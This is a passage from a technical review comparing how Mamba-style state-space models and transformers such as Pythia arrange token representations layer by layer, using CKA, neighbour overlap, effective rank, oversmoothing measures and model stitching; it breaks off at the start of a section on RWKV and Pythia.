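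## The geometry of Mamba and Pythia layer by layer

Matching features one at a time leaves out how a model arranges them, such as which directions of the residual stream carry most of the variation and which tokens end up close together. Researchers study this geometry by running the same tokens through two models and comparing the resulting vectors. Amit Ben-Artzy and Roy Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem did this at every layer of Pythia, Mamba and three other models in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*. They conclude that the overall arrangement of the vectors differs greatly between models, but that individual tokens have much the same neighbours. This conclusion depends on how they measured similarity, because the two standard measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

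### CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap

Linear CKA compares the vectors that two models produce for the same n tokens, after subtracting each model's average vector. For every pair of tokens i and j, let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of their vectors in the first model and Lᵢⱼ the dot product in the second. Then

CKA = Σ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

where the sums run over all pairs. The score is 1 if the two sets of dot products are proportional. Rotating a model's whole space or scaling it up does not change the score, but stretching some directions more than others does.

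Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of a token's k closest tokens that two models have in common. It depends only on the ranking of distances, which are usually measured by the angle between vectors.

Suppose three models each represent six texts by a single number (all invented):

| Text | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| b | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 6 | 4 |
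| d | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| e | −4 | −4 | −1 |
| f | −6 | −6 | −6 |

With one number per text, linear CKA is the squared correlation. In both model A and model B, the nearest neighbours are a and b, c and d, and e and f, so the models' overlap for k = 1 is 1. Their CKA is only (56 / 106)² = 0.28 because the pairs sit in a different order along the line. Models A and C place the texts in roughly the same order, with a at one end and f at the other, and their CKA is (88 / 106)² = 0.69. But no text has the same nearest neighbour in both, so their overlap is 0. Shuffling the texts at random would give an average of 0.2 on either measure.

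The model most similar to A is therefore C by CKA and B by neighbour overlap. CKA mostly reflects the large differences between inputs, while neighbour overlap reflects the small ones.

### How the models spread their variance

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a cloud of vectors varies most, called the first principal component or PC1. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. A cloud is isotropic if it varies equally in all directions and anisotropic if a few directions dominate. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe each layer with three numbers:

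- The PC1 share is the fraction of total variance that lies along the first principal component.
- IsoScore is 1 for a perfectly even cloud and 0 for a line.
- RankMe is an effective rank, meaning roughly how many directions the vectors use. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values (the square roots of the variances, up to a constant) after dividing them by their sum.

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, define their score through a seven-step procedure. With d directions and variances v₁ to v_d, the steps reduce to

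IsoScore = (P − 1) / (d − 1), where P = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²

P equals d if all the variances are the same and 1 if only one is above zero. A cloud with four directions shows how the three numbers react as one direction takes over:

| Variances | PC1 share | IsoScore | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 1 | 4 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.31 | 3.6 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 97% | 0.02 | 2.2 |

RankMe falls most slowly because taking square roots gives the small directions more weight.

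Ben-Artzy and Schwartz collected about 500,000 token vectors per layer from 1,500 educational web texts, using two transformers (Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B), two SSMs (Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B, which shares Falcon's tokenizer) and a 3-billion-parameter Jamba2. The transformers had much lower IsoScores and much higher PC1 shares than the SSMs, regardless of size. The SSMs also had a higher RankMe than transformers of the same size, except in the final layers. Llama and Qwen transformers fit the same pattern.

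Across five different samples of text, each measure varied by about 1% or less at any layer of the two 1.4-billion-parameter models. Pythia was clearly more anisotropic than Mamba, even though earlier work by Machina and Mercer had found Pythia less anisotropic than other transformer families.

*Lost in State Space* seems to contradict this, but it measured the recurrent state, whereas Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured the residual stream. For ten sentences on unrelated subjects, the final states of a pretrained Mamba had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, so they all pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Averaging the model's token outputs for the same sentences instead gave a similarity of 0.453.

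Cosine similarity also depends on the mean of the vectors, not only on their spread. Adding the same large vector to every point in an even cloud pushes all the cosines toward 1 but leaves the variances unchanged. Rudman and colleagues show that subtracting the mean brings average cosine similarity close to 0, whatever the shape of the cloud. A high cosine between Mamba's states may therefore come mostly from a large shared offset.

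### Jamba2's attention layers

Jamba2 is a better test of the effect of architecture than a comparison of Pythia and Mamba, because its attention and Mamba layers belong to one network and were trained together. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that the PC1 share jumped after each attention layer and then declined steadily over the Mamba layers that followed, while RankMe dropped after attention and then recovered. A layer can only add to the residual stream, so the Mamba layers must be adding variance in other directions or partly cancelling the dominant one.

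The text also states that IsoScore rises after attention layers and describes this as a move towards transformer-like geometry. These claims conflict, since the transformers in the study have lower IsoScores than the SSMs. The IsoScore formula also makes a rise unlikely. If the PC1 share is s, P cannot exceed 1/s², so a rise in the share from 20% to 40% lowers the upper bound on P from 25 to 6.25. IsoScore could still rise if the other large components shrank enough, but RankMe would then tend to rise too, and it falls.

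The figure caption lists only the PC1 share as increasing after attention, so the sentence probably contains an error and IsoScore falls. The PC1 and RankMe results are enough to support the main claim that attention concentrates variance. They also agree with earlier work by Godey and colleagues, which traced anisotropy in transformers to self-attention.

### Whether the dominant direction holds more information

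A model that puts most of its variance in one direction might store less information in its vectors, or store it in fewer dimensions. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz ran three tests of these possibilities.

The first test used autoencoders, small networks that compress a vector to r numbers and then rebuild it, with one trained for each layer and value of r on about 4 million tokens. The test replaced one token's vector at one layer with the rebuilt version and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. The KL divergence followed a similar pattern across the layers of Mamba-1.4B and Pythia-1.4B, except that Mamba's last layer was much more sensitive to the replacement.

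In Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's results, the models' capacities appear to match less closely at small bottlenecks, although the paper calls them tightly matched. With a bottleneck of 64 numbers, the two models' layer-by-layer curves had a Pearson correlation of 0.857. The concordance coefficient, which also drops if one curve lies above the other, was only 0.638. With 512 numbers, these rose to 0.911 and 0.830. The models agree least at the tightest bottleneck, where a real difference in capacity would show most clearly. These figures exclude Mamba's last layer.

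The second test used linear probes with limited rank, trained on LAMA, a dataset that pairs facts such as a person's occupation or a country's official language with Wikipedia sentences that state them. The probes were trained to identify a fact's object, such as "sitcom" in a sentence about the genre of *The Simpsons*, from the vector at the object's last token. Each probe compresses this vector to r numbers, then scores every possible object. For the same r, probes on the two architectures were about equally accurate at all layers.

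The result is weaker evidence about factual knowledge than it sounds, because the probe has to identify the word the model has just read and can do well just by recognising the current token. The test does show that Mamba and Pythia keep the identity of a word in subspaces of similar size. Probing at the last token before the object would better test whether the model knows the fact.

For the third test, they computed principal components for each relation (a type of fact, such as occupation) and either removed the top few or kept only those. Probe accuracy fell at similar rates in both architectures. They conclude that the transformers' dominant direction reflects something structural and doesn't hold a disproportionate share of factual knowledge. However, if they fitted the components to each relation's own vectors, as their description suggests, the top component within a relation may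 not be the direction that dominates in general text. Removing the top component computed from general text would test the conclusion more directly.

The dominant direction may come from a small number of tokens. Transformers often give the first token of a text a vector many times longer than the rest. The sample had 1,500 texts, so about 0.3% of its tokens were first tokens. If their vectors were 20 times the typical length and all pointed the same way, they would account for more than half of the total variance. That would explain why the dominant direction has so little effect on the probes. Recomputing the three measures without first tokens would test this explanation.

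### Whitening before CKA

Uneven variance also distorts CKA, because directions with large variance dominate the dot products between tokens. Suppose two models represent the same 100 properties along 100 separate directions, and each token's relative position along every direction is the same in both models. One model gives every direction equal variance, while the other puts half of its variance on one direction and splits the rest evenly among the other 99. Their CKA is about 0.20, even though rescaling each direction separately would make their representations identical.

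To remove this effect, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz first whiten the vectors, multiplying each one by the inverse square root of the model's covariance matrix, Σ^(−1/2), so that every direction has the same variance. They estimate Σ from 10,000 tokens of general text and use it for all comparisons. Whitening each relation's vectors separately would have equalized the variance within each relation and so erased its shape.

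After whitening, the similarity between Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B was low over general text and much higher within a single relation. The gap also appeared without whitening, when the best-matching layers had an average CKA of 0.78 within relations and 0.52 over general text.

Whitening also has a drawback, because it gives the directions with the least variance, including any that are mostly noise, as much weight as those with the most. When a sample is whitened with its own covariance, CKA between two models of equal width is the average squared correlation over matched pairs of directions. Both 1.4-billion-parameter models have vectors of 2,048 numbers. If they agreed perfectly on their 200 highest-variance directions and had nothing in common in the other 1,848, the whitened score would be about 0.10 before counting chance agreement. Two models can therefore have a low score over general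 text and still agree closely on the directions that account for most of the variance.

The sample sizes also complicate the comparison. LAMA has at most 1,000 facts per relation, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used one sentence for each, whereas their general-text score uses about 10,000 tokens. For unrelated vectors spread evenly over d dimensions, the chance CKA with n inputs is d / (n + d), so 2,048 dimensions give 0.67 with 1,000 inputs and 0.17 with 10,000. The vectors within one relation surely vary in far fewer directions, which lowers the chance level. With 200 directions and 1,000 inputs, it would be 0.17. But nobody knows the actual number of directions, so some of the high alignment within relations could come from the smaller samples.

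Repeated samples changed the scores by only 0.15% on average for general text and 0.56% for LAMA. This rules out random noise, but it would not reveal a chance level that is the same in every sample. The shuffling procedure of Gröger and colleagues would correct for that chance level by turning a score s into (s − τ) / (1 − τ), where τ is the threshold from the shuffled runs. With a τ of 0.67, a raw score of 0.80 would become 0.39.

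This problem affects the unwhitened gap between 0.78 and 0.52 less. Pythia's variance is concentrated in a few directions, so chance agreement without whitening should be small at either sample size. I expect similarity within relations to remain somewhat higher after a correction, though probably by less than in the whitened scores.

It is less clear what that similarity consists of. The continent relation, for example, has only a handful of possible objects. Vectors for "Europe" will cluster together in any competent model, as will vectors for "Asia", and CKA is high if both models form the same few clusters. On general text, high CKA requires both models to arrange thousands of different words similarly.

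Narrowing the inputs had the opposite effect in image models. *Dogs aren't Cars* reports that restricting the images to dog breeds removed the easy signal of broad categories and exposed disagreement between architectures. Sentences from a single LAMA relation still fall into easy categories, one for each object. Comparing Mamba and Pythia only on sentences whose object is Europe would be closer to the dog-breed experiment and would show whether the models also agree on finer distinctions.

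### Neighbours at the same relative depth

Neighbour overlap requires no whitening because it depends only on which tokens are closest. The main evidence on how it changes with depth comes from transformers. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open-weight models from five companies and institutes, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. At every layer, they found the ten nearest neighbours of each text's last-token vector.

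One example is a text about an ice-climbing course. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of its ten nearest neighbours, many of which ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. But the neighbours at Llama's layer 30 had nothing in common with those at its layer 10, so the text's neighbours had changed in a similar way in both models.

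In all pairs of the 24 models, layers at similar relative depths had more similar neighbours than layers at different depths. The difference was statistically significant for every pair, even after correcting for dependence between adjacent layers (the largest p-value was 0.005). Overlap was about as high in the middle layers as in the early and late ones.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz extended the comparison to SSMs using 10,000 individual tokens from educational web texts, again with ten neighbours, so chance overlap would be 0.001. They report high overlap between Mamba and Pythia at corresponding depths, and the same pattern for FalconMamba and Falcon. Drawing five separate batches of 2,000 tokens changed the scores by only about 0.01. The result fits the depth pattern that Wang and colleagues found for matched SAE features, and the method needs no trained dictionary.

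Mamba-1.4B again has twice as many layers (48) as Pythia-1.4B (24), so comparing them still cannot show whether layers correspond by share of total depth or by number of operations. The number of operations may matter too. When Wolfram and Schein compared the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B with the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the early layers corresponded almost one to one, and the larger model's extra layers fell mainly in the middle. They suggest that every model needs a similar number of layers to parse its input, while the more abstract processing in the middle can be compressed into fewer layers.

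Comparing Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-2.8B, which has 64 layers, would distinguish between two explanations of how Mamba's layers correspond to Pythia's. Layer 8 of Pythia should match layer 21 of Mamba if layers correspond by share of depth, or layer 16 if two Mamba blocks always perform the function of one transformer layer.

As with the SAE features, token identity probably accounts for part of the overlap, because words repeat often in a sample of 10,000 tokens. Suppose both models place every occurrence of a word closer to its other occurrences than to anything else. If a word occurs 21 times, each occurrence then has 20 candidates for its ten neighbours, so the expected overlap by chance is 0.5. The expected overlap is 1 for a word that occurs 11 times, but only 0.02 for one that occurs 500 times, so high overlap on such common words would be evidence that the models treat context similarly.

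Ben-Artzy and Schwartz include randomly initialised networks in their comparison, which helps show how much overlap exists before training. A stricter test would shuffle tokens only among occurrences of the same word, the kind of restricted shuffle that Gröger and colleagues call for when inputs come in groups. Repetition affects Wolfram and Schein's comparison of whole texts less, but the example with the Twitter links shows that the last token of a text can also reflect something superficial.

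### How local the agreement is

Mamba and Pythia have low similarity overall but high similarity among neighbours, which resembles the local convergence that Gröger and colleagues found between image and text models after correcting for chance. The image and text models agreed on which inputs were close together but not on how close they were. A version of CKA that responds only to nearby points showed no alignment after correction. Mamba and Pythia may likewise agree on a token's neighbours but not on their distances, though no one has run this test on them.

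In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) dispute the word "local", because the tenth-nearest neighbour among 1,024 inputs is not very near. When they kept k at 10 and enlarged the set of candidates from 1,024 image-text pairs to 15 million, the neighbour overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They argue that the neighbour scores in Gröger and colleagues' study reflect broad categories, so the local similarity that survived and the global similarity that vanished both reflect the same coarse agreement.

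This criticism is probably less damaging for Mamba and Pythia. In the same experiments, overlap between two models of the same modality stayed stable as the set of candidates grew, and two language models trained on the same text should be at least as alike as those pairs. Still, 10,000 tokens is a small set. Rerunning the neighbour comparison with a few million tokens would take little compute and would show how fine-grained the agreement is.

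*A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow* (2025) tracks how similar the tokens within one text become to each other from layer to layer. This differs from neighbour overlap between models, because two models could give every token the same neighbours while one places all its tokens much closer together. The agreement between models may not hold at the final layer, where Mamba's vectors are most sensitive to compression and where an earlier comparison of five models found lower overlap for pairs that included Mamba.

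### Alignment early in training

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used EleutherAI's published snapshots of Pythia from throughout its training to find when its similarity to Mamba appears. No such snapshots exist for Mamba, so they compared each stage of Pythia with the finished Mamba. By step 5,000, about 4% of the way through training, CKA and neighbour overlap with Mamba were already high, and Pythia was as similar to the finished Mamba as to its own final version.

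The overall shape of Pythia's cloud took longer to settle. IsoScore and the PC1 share moved steadily towards their final values and stabilised about a quarter of the way through training, while RankMe rose and then fell. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* reports a similar course for effective rank in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo, another family of transformers. Effective rank collapsed during a brief warm-up, expanded while the models' memorisation of short word sequences peaked, then shrank again.

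Ben-Artzy and Schwartz interpret the early alignment as local structure becoming fixed before global structure. The alignment also suggests that their measures mostly detect what language models learn early, such as word identity, grammar and common word sequences. Pythia did 96% of its training after step 5,000, but little of what it learned then seems to have brought it closer to Mamba on these scores. The differences between a good language model and a mediocre one probably have little effect on CKA and neighbour overlap.

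*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* (ICML 2026) supports this more directly. It compares two-layer transformers with two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM), on five artificial tasks that include modular arithmetic and retrieving stored associations. The researchers trained eight copies of each model from different seeds. CKA between architectures was moderate even when all the models performed near chance. Since the models had evidently learned no solution they could share, the similarity must have come from the structure of the inputs or from shared shortcuts.

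The study also found more similarity within the recurrent family than between recurrent models and transformers. The gap was largest for Dyck-2, a task that requires keeping track of nested brackets of two types, where a normalised index of convergence was 0.90 within the recurrent family and 0.55 to 0.68 between families. Skill is a confounder here as well, because the recurrent models did much better than the transformers under the shared training setup. Some of the gap may therefore reflect whether the models learned the task. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's models are much closer in skill, which makes their comparison cleaner, but their inputs are far from the tasks where a fixed-size state should matter most. Their texts for the general geometry have at most 512 tokens, and the general-text CKA uses passages of only 100 tokens.

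## How token representations grow alike with depth

As a text passes through a model's layers, the vectors of its different tokens can become nearly the same, which researchers call oversmoothing. In *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) report that transformers make token vectors alike in early layers and separate them again near the output, while state-space models (SSMs) keep them distinct early and make them alike in deep layers. They conclude that oversmoothing comes from the architecture in transformers and from training in SSMs.

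### Why layers blend tokens

Attention gives each token a weighted average of values from itself and earlier tokens, and repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors more alike. Suppose three tokens have the one-number vectors 6, 0 and 3, and each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token. The vectors become 6, 3 and 3 after one layer, 6, 4.5 and 4 after two, and 6, 5.25 and 4.83 after three. The second and third move towards the first, which stays at 6.

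A real transformer layer adds the average to the old vector instead of replacing it, and its feed-forward network can widen the differences again. Trained transformers therefore don't always make token representations more alike. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (2024) reports that representations grew more alike with depth in four image models trained on ImageNet, grew less alike in a small one trained on CIFAR, and alternated between the two in a BERT-style language model trained on the Pile.

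*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) compared the similarity of image patches in a vision transformer and a vision version of Mamba, and attributed the difference to softmax, which makes a transformer's attention weights positive and forces them to sum to one. Mamba has no such step, but its state can also average, since in its simplest form it is a running average of the inputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) argues theoretically that state-space models (SSMs) inevitably tend towards oversmoothing, where token representations become too similar, as they get deeper. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that SSMs only learn to oversmooth.

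The same paper measures smoothing with a sharpness score:

sharpness = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2 (N − 1) Σ ‖xᵢ‖²)

The upper sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tokens, and N is the number of tokens. If all the vectors have the same length, the score equals 1 minus their average cosine similarity, so a score of 0 means the vectors are identical. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, the output of every block's memory was less sharp than its input. Sharpness fell rapidly in the deeper layers, and more slowly in a transformer of the same size.

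### Similarity between tokens in five models

Hoang and colleagues compared two transformers, GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B, with Mamba-2.8B and two sizes of its successor, Mamba2. All five were trained on the Pile. They measured similarity on texts of about 2,000 tokens from two tasks: answering a question from a set of documents, and finding the value for a key in a list of random 128-bit identifiers. At each layer, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens in a text.

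| Model | Layers | Average similarity in most layers | At the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 32 | about 0.9 | about 0.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | about 0.7 | about 0.3 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 64 | about 0.1 | about 0.7 |
| Mamba2-2.7B | 64 | about 0.3 | still low |

The similarity between token representations in Mamba-2.8B starts to rise around layer 40. Mamba2-2.7B has no comparable rise, so only one of the two large SSMs follows the pattern that Hoang and colleagues attribute to SSMs in general.

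A high cosine similarity between tokens doesn't mean that a model has lost the differences between them, because a large vector shared by all tokens raises the cosine. If what remains of each token after removing that vector is unrelated across tokens, an average cosine of 0.9 leaves 10% of the squared length for the differences, which later layers can still use. The dominant direction that *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* found in transformers would raise the cosine this way if most tokens have the same sign along it.

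Hoang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each token's vectors at adjacent layers. In the transformers, it stayed near 1 until it fell to 0.7 at the end. In Mamba2-2.7B, it moved between 0.2 and 0.4 until layer 51, then rose to 0.8. In Mamba-2.8B, it started at 0.3 and dropped to zero or below at layers 30 and 41. They interpret these results to mean that SSMs continually revise their representations.

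The Mamba numbers are hard to reconcile with a residual stream. Each layer adds its update to the stream, so the cosine between one layer and the next can be zero only if the update completely cancels the old vector. Mamba-2.8B is unlikely to do this at two points in the middle of the network. The researchers may have recorded each layer's update for these models instead of the running sum. If so, the low similarity between Mamba's tokens would also describe the updates.

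### Effective rank in 21 models

A later version of the paper covers six transformers, nine linear RNNs and six hybrids, and its equations show that its measurements come from the residual stream. It adds normalised effective rank (RankMe), computed over the tokens of one text.

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) distinguishes oversmoothing, where tokens become indistinguishable, from rank collapse, where they fall into a low-dimensional subspace. Effective rank can therefore be low without oversmoothing in this strict sense. For example, if half the tokens in a text had the vector v and the other half −v, the rank would be 1, but the two halves would point in opposite directions.

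These are the values for a few of the models on GovReport, a collection of government reports:

| Model | Type | Highest effective rank at any layer | At the last layer | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 0.548 | 0.528 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Transformer | 0.575 | 0.378 | 66% |
| Mamba-2.8B | Linear RNN | 0.630 | 0.199 | 32% |
| Mamba2-2.7B | Linear RNN | 0.504 | 0.195 | 39% |
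| RWKV-7-1.5B | Linear RNN | 0.502 | 0.342 | 68% |
| Gated DeltaNet-1.3B | Linear RNN | 0.451 | 0.451 | 100% |
| Falcon-H1-1.5B | Hybrid | 0.498 | 0.083 | 17% |

Across five collections of ordinary text, the transformers keep 88 to 93% of their peak rank on average, the linear RNNs 56 to 63%, and the hybrids 55 to 63%. By this measure, Mamba does lose diversity in its late layers, which fits the finding in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* that SSMs have higher effective rank than transformers in all but the final layers.

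However, this loss of rank isn't a general property of fixed-size states. DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet keep all of their peak rank on all five collections, and Qwen2.5-32B, a transformer, loses about as much as RWKV-7 does. The hybrids keep about as much on average as the linear RNNs, but they vary widely. On GovReport, Falcon-H1 keeps 17% and Qwen3.5-2B keeps 90%.

Cosine similarity divides the models less clearly. Pythia's similarity at the last layer was 76 to 88% of its highest value on four of the collections, so its tokens separated only a little at the end. On the fifth, Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, the figure was 42%, close to the proportion in the original tasks, where similarity fell from 0.7 to 0.3. Mamba2-2.7B's figures were nearly the same, at 80 to 86% on the four collections and 38% on Qasper. By this measure Mamba2 behaves like a transformer, and how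 strongly tokens separate again depends a good deal on the text.

Whether rank rises or falls can also depend on how it is measured. In some hybrids, effective rank rose at attention layers while a version that squares the singular values fell. Hoang and colleagues show how this can happen using an example with singular values of 10, 2 and eight values of 0.1. Changing them to 12, 2 and eight values of 0.2 raises the effective rank from 2.19 to 2.49 and lowers the squared version from 1.19 to 1.15. The largest value grows, but so do the small ones. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* reported that rank fell after the attention layers of Jamba2. Both studies find that attention strengthens the leading direction, but they differ on what happens to the others.

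### The theoretical argument

The original paper supports its measurements with a theorem about a single layer. It takes h⁽⁰⁾, the vectors that enter the layer, to be independent random vectors with mean zero and variance σ², and computes the expected size of ‖h⁽¹⁾ − h⁽⁰⁾‖², which is how far the layer moves them. The derivation leaves out layer normalisation and replaces the smooth nonlinear functions with x/2. For a text of n tokens it arrives at

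transformer: σ² n β_T / 4 + σ² γ_T + α_T

Mamba: at most σ⁴ α_M / (16 n²) + σ⁴ β_M / 4

Here α, β and γ are positive constants that depend on the weights. The Mamba bound also assumes that the state decays by at least a fixed proportion at every token. Because the transformer's expression grows with n and the Mamba bound does not, Hoang and colleagues conclude that Mamba's representations are more stable at every text length.

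The growth with n seems to come from a slip in the derivation. The transformer's variance is a sum over all n tokens. The corresponding step for Mamba is described as a sum over tokens, but its formula covers only one. Adding the missing sum turns the last Mamba term into n σ⁴ β_M / 4, so both expressions grow with n. For long texts, the transformer then moves its vectors further only if β_T is larger than σ² β_M, which depends on the weights and input scale. Even without this correction, the proof for n = 1 requires σ² to be below a certain limit.

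Even a corrected theorem would reveal little about oversmoothing, because it concerns how far vectors move, not whether they move closer together. A layer that adds the same large vector to every token can have the same score as one that pushes the tokens apart. The paper's measurements don't follow the theorem either. Hoang and colleagues measured variation across all layers, with lower numbers meaning more stable representations. At 2,000 tokens, they found 0.36 for Mamba-2.8B, 1.15 for Pythia-2.8B, 3.28 for Mamba2-2.7B and 3.82 for GPT-Neo-2.7B. They attribute these differences to the individual models, not the type of architecture.

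The later version replaces this argument with more modest results. One is a specific setting of Mamba2's weights under which two initially different tokens end up pointing in the same direction after many blocks, although each block changes them only slightly. Another is that an attention head can give each of any number of later tokens an almost exact copy of a different earlier token's value, so attention can pass on distinct information without averaging it away. Both are proofs that suitable weights exist, so neither predicts what a trained model will do.

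### Random weights

To separate the effects of architecture from those of training, Hoang and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, using three standard methods (Gaussian, Xavier and He) that differ in how large they make the weights. In the original study, GPT-Neo's tokens had an average similarity of 0.75 to 1 whether the weights were trained or random. Mamba2's tokens had an average similarity of 0 to 0.25 when the weights were random, and a higher one after training. These results are the evidence that oversmoothing is intrinsic to transformers and learned in SSMs.

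Mamba2 was an odd choice for the test, since its similarity stays at around 0.3 even after training. The later version has results for all 21 models. These are effective ranks at the last layer on GovReport:

| Model | Trained | Gaussian | Xavier | He |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.528 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.559 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.378 | 0.606 | 0.009 | 0.079 |
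| Mamba-2.8B | 0.199 | 0.726 | 0.632 | 0.747 |
| Gated DeltaNet-1.3B | 0.451 | 0.786 | 0.725 | 0.753 |

The test does show that transformers and linear RNNs usually differ before training. With random weights, the six transformers average between 0.07 and 0.24 depending on the recipe, and the nine linear RNNs between 0.67 and 0.73. The order was the same when the researchers kept the trained token embeddings of Pythia and Mamba and randomised only the other weights. Softmax averaging probably explains the transformers' low values. Mamba's gate, which depends on the current token, may help keep token representations distinct before training.

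The evidence doesn't establish that the architecture causes the smoothing in trained transformers, because training has a large effect in both families. Pythia's final rank more than doubles with training, while Mamba's falls by more than two thirds, so trained Pythia has more diverse token representations than trained Mamba. GPT-Neo's cosines are similar before and after training, but they could have different causes, because training changes every weight.

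Random weights also do not isolate the effect of the architecture. Qwen2.5-32B has a final rank of 0.606 with Gaussian weights and 0.009 with Xavier weights, so the choice of initialization alone determines whether the untrained model looks more diverse than the trained one or severely collapsed. Developers usually scale down some of a deep network's starting weights, so the three generic initializations may not match those used for any of these models.

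The split between "built in" and "learned" also treats architecture and training as alternatives, though they work together. Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B were trained on the same text with the same objective, so if late blending came from training alone, Pythia should have learned it too. More likely, something about Mamba that does not apply to Gated DeltaNet makes late blending useful or hard to avoid during training. Training several architectures with the same recipe and several seeds, and measuring them at regular points, would show when the two families diverge. The later version's abstract replaces the split with the claim that the profiles depend on the pretrained weights.

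### Middle layers and useful information

Token representations can grow alike and still hold information that a linear probe can read. Hoang and colleagues used linear probes on the last token of each text to identify which document or key-value pair contained the answer. In both transformers, accuracy peaked around layer 10 of 32, well inside the range where their tokens are most similar, and fell towards the output as the tokens separated. Accuracy peaked between layers 4 and 14 of 64 in Mamba2-2.7B, and at about layer 28 or later in Mamba-2.8B.

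These results fit the earlier point that token representations can share a large component and still keep their individual differences. A probe that distinguishes 11 positions also needs at most ten directions out of more than a thousand, so effective rank is a poor guide to whether it will succeed. Hoang and colleagues report a smaller drop from the best layer to the last in SSMs than in transformers, but the difference is modest for the best-matched pair. At 1,000 tokens, the drop was 14.0 percentage points for Pythia-2.8B and 11.7 for Mamba-2.8B.

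*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for middle layers on a broader set of 32 text-embedding tasks, in which one vector represents a whole text for purposes such as classification or search. In both transformers and SSMs, intermediate layers consistently gave better features than the last layer.

The advantage appears in both families even though their tokens become alike at different depths, so oversmoothing is unlikely to be the cause. A simpler explanation is their shared training objective. The last layers of either model have to turn a general representation into a next-token prediction, which doesn't need everything that a classifier or search engine could use. Neither study tests this directly.

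Mamba's distinct early tokens may not be an advantage either, because a token that has taken in little from its context will stay different from its neighbours. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, trace some of Mamba's recall failures to a delay in using context. They found that a token's vector took nearly ten layers to reflect whether the token mattered to an earlier question.

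## Translating between the representations of frozen models

CKA and neighbour overlap compare two models' activations without testing whether either model can use the other's. If a recurrent model represents text much as a transformer does, a simple map should turn its activations into ones that the transformer's later layers can use. Researchers test this by stitching, in which they freeze both models, join the first layers of one to the last layers of the other with a small trained map, and measure how well the combined model performs.

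### How stitching works

The model that supplies the first layers is the sender, and the model that supplies the last layers is the receiver. For a text x, the stitched model computes

output = B_late( T( A_early(x) ) )

where A_early is the sender's first layers, B_late is the receiver's last layers, and T is the map between them. T is usually affine, T(h) = W h + b, with the same W and b for every token. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as the loss of this combined model, with the best available T, minus the loss of the receiver alone. They keep T simple because a powerful map could learn to do the missing computation itself. As a check, they stitched an untrained image network into a trained one, and the penalty was high, especially at late layers.

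The penalty has some advantages over CKA. Appending 1,000 random numbers to every vector in the sender would lower CKA, but T can ignore them. The penalty is also measured in the task's units, such as next-token loss, and it depends on direction, so A may work as a sender for B even if B fails as a sender for A.

The result also depends on how T is fitted. Direct matching minimises the distance between T's output and the receiver's own vector at that point in the text. Task-loss matching trains T on the final answers of the stitched model. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) compared the two on image classifiers, using the requirement that a layer should be most similar to itself. Direct matching always met this requirement, but task-loss matching met it in only 64% of cases for a ResNet and 24% for a small vision transformer. They argue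 that task-loss training tends to produce activations that the receiver would not normally have but that still yield correct answers. Direct matching can instead understate similarity, because it penalises errors in directions that the receiver's later layers ignore (*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, 2025).

Stitching increases next-token loss even between closely related transformers. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps by direct matching, with an added term that makes the maps in the two directions undo each other. Joining the first layers of GPT-2 small to the last layers of GPT-2 medium gave a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone. The larger model's upper layers therefore gave no improvement over the small model.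 Joining Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M gave 3.99, worse than either model alone (3.60 and 3.14).

### A shared space for RWKV and Pythia

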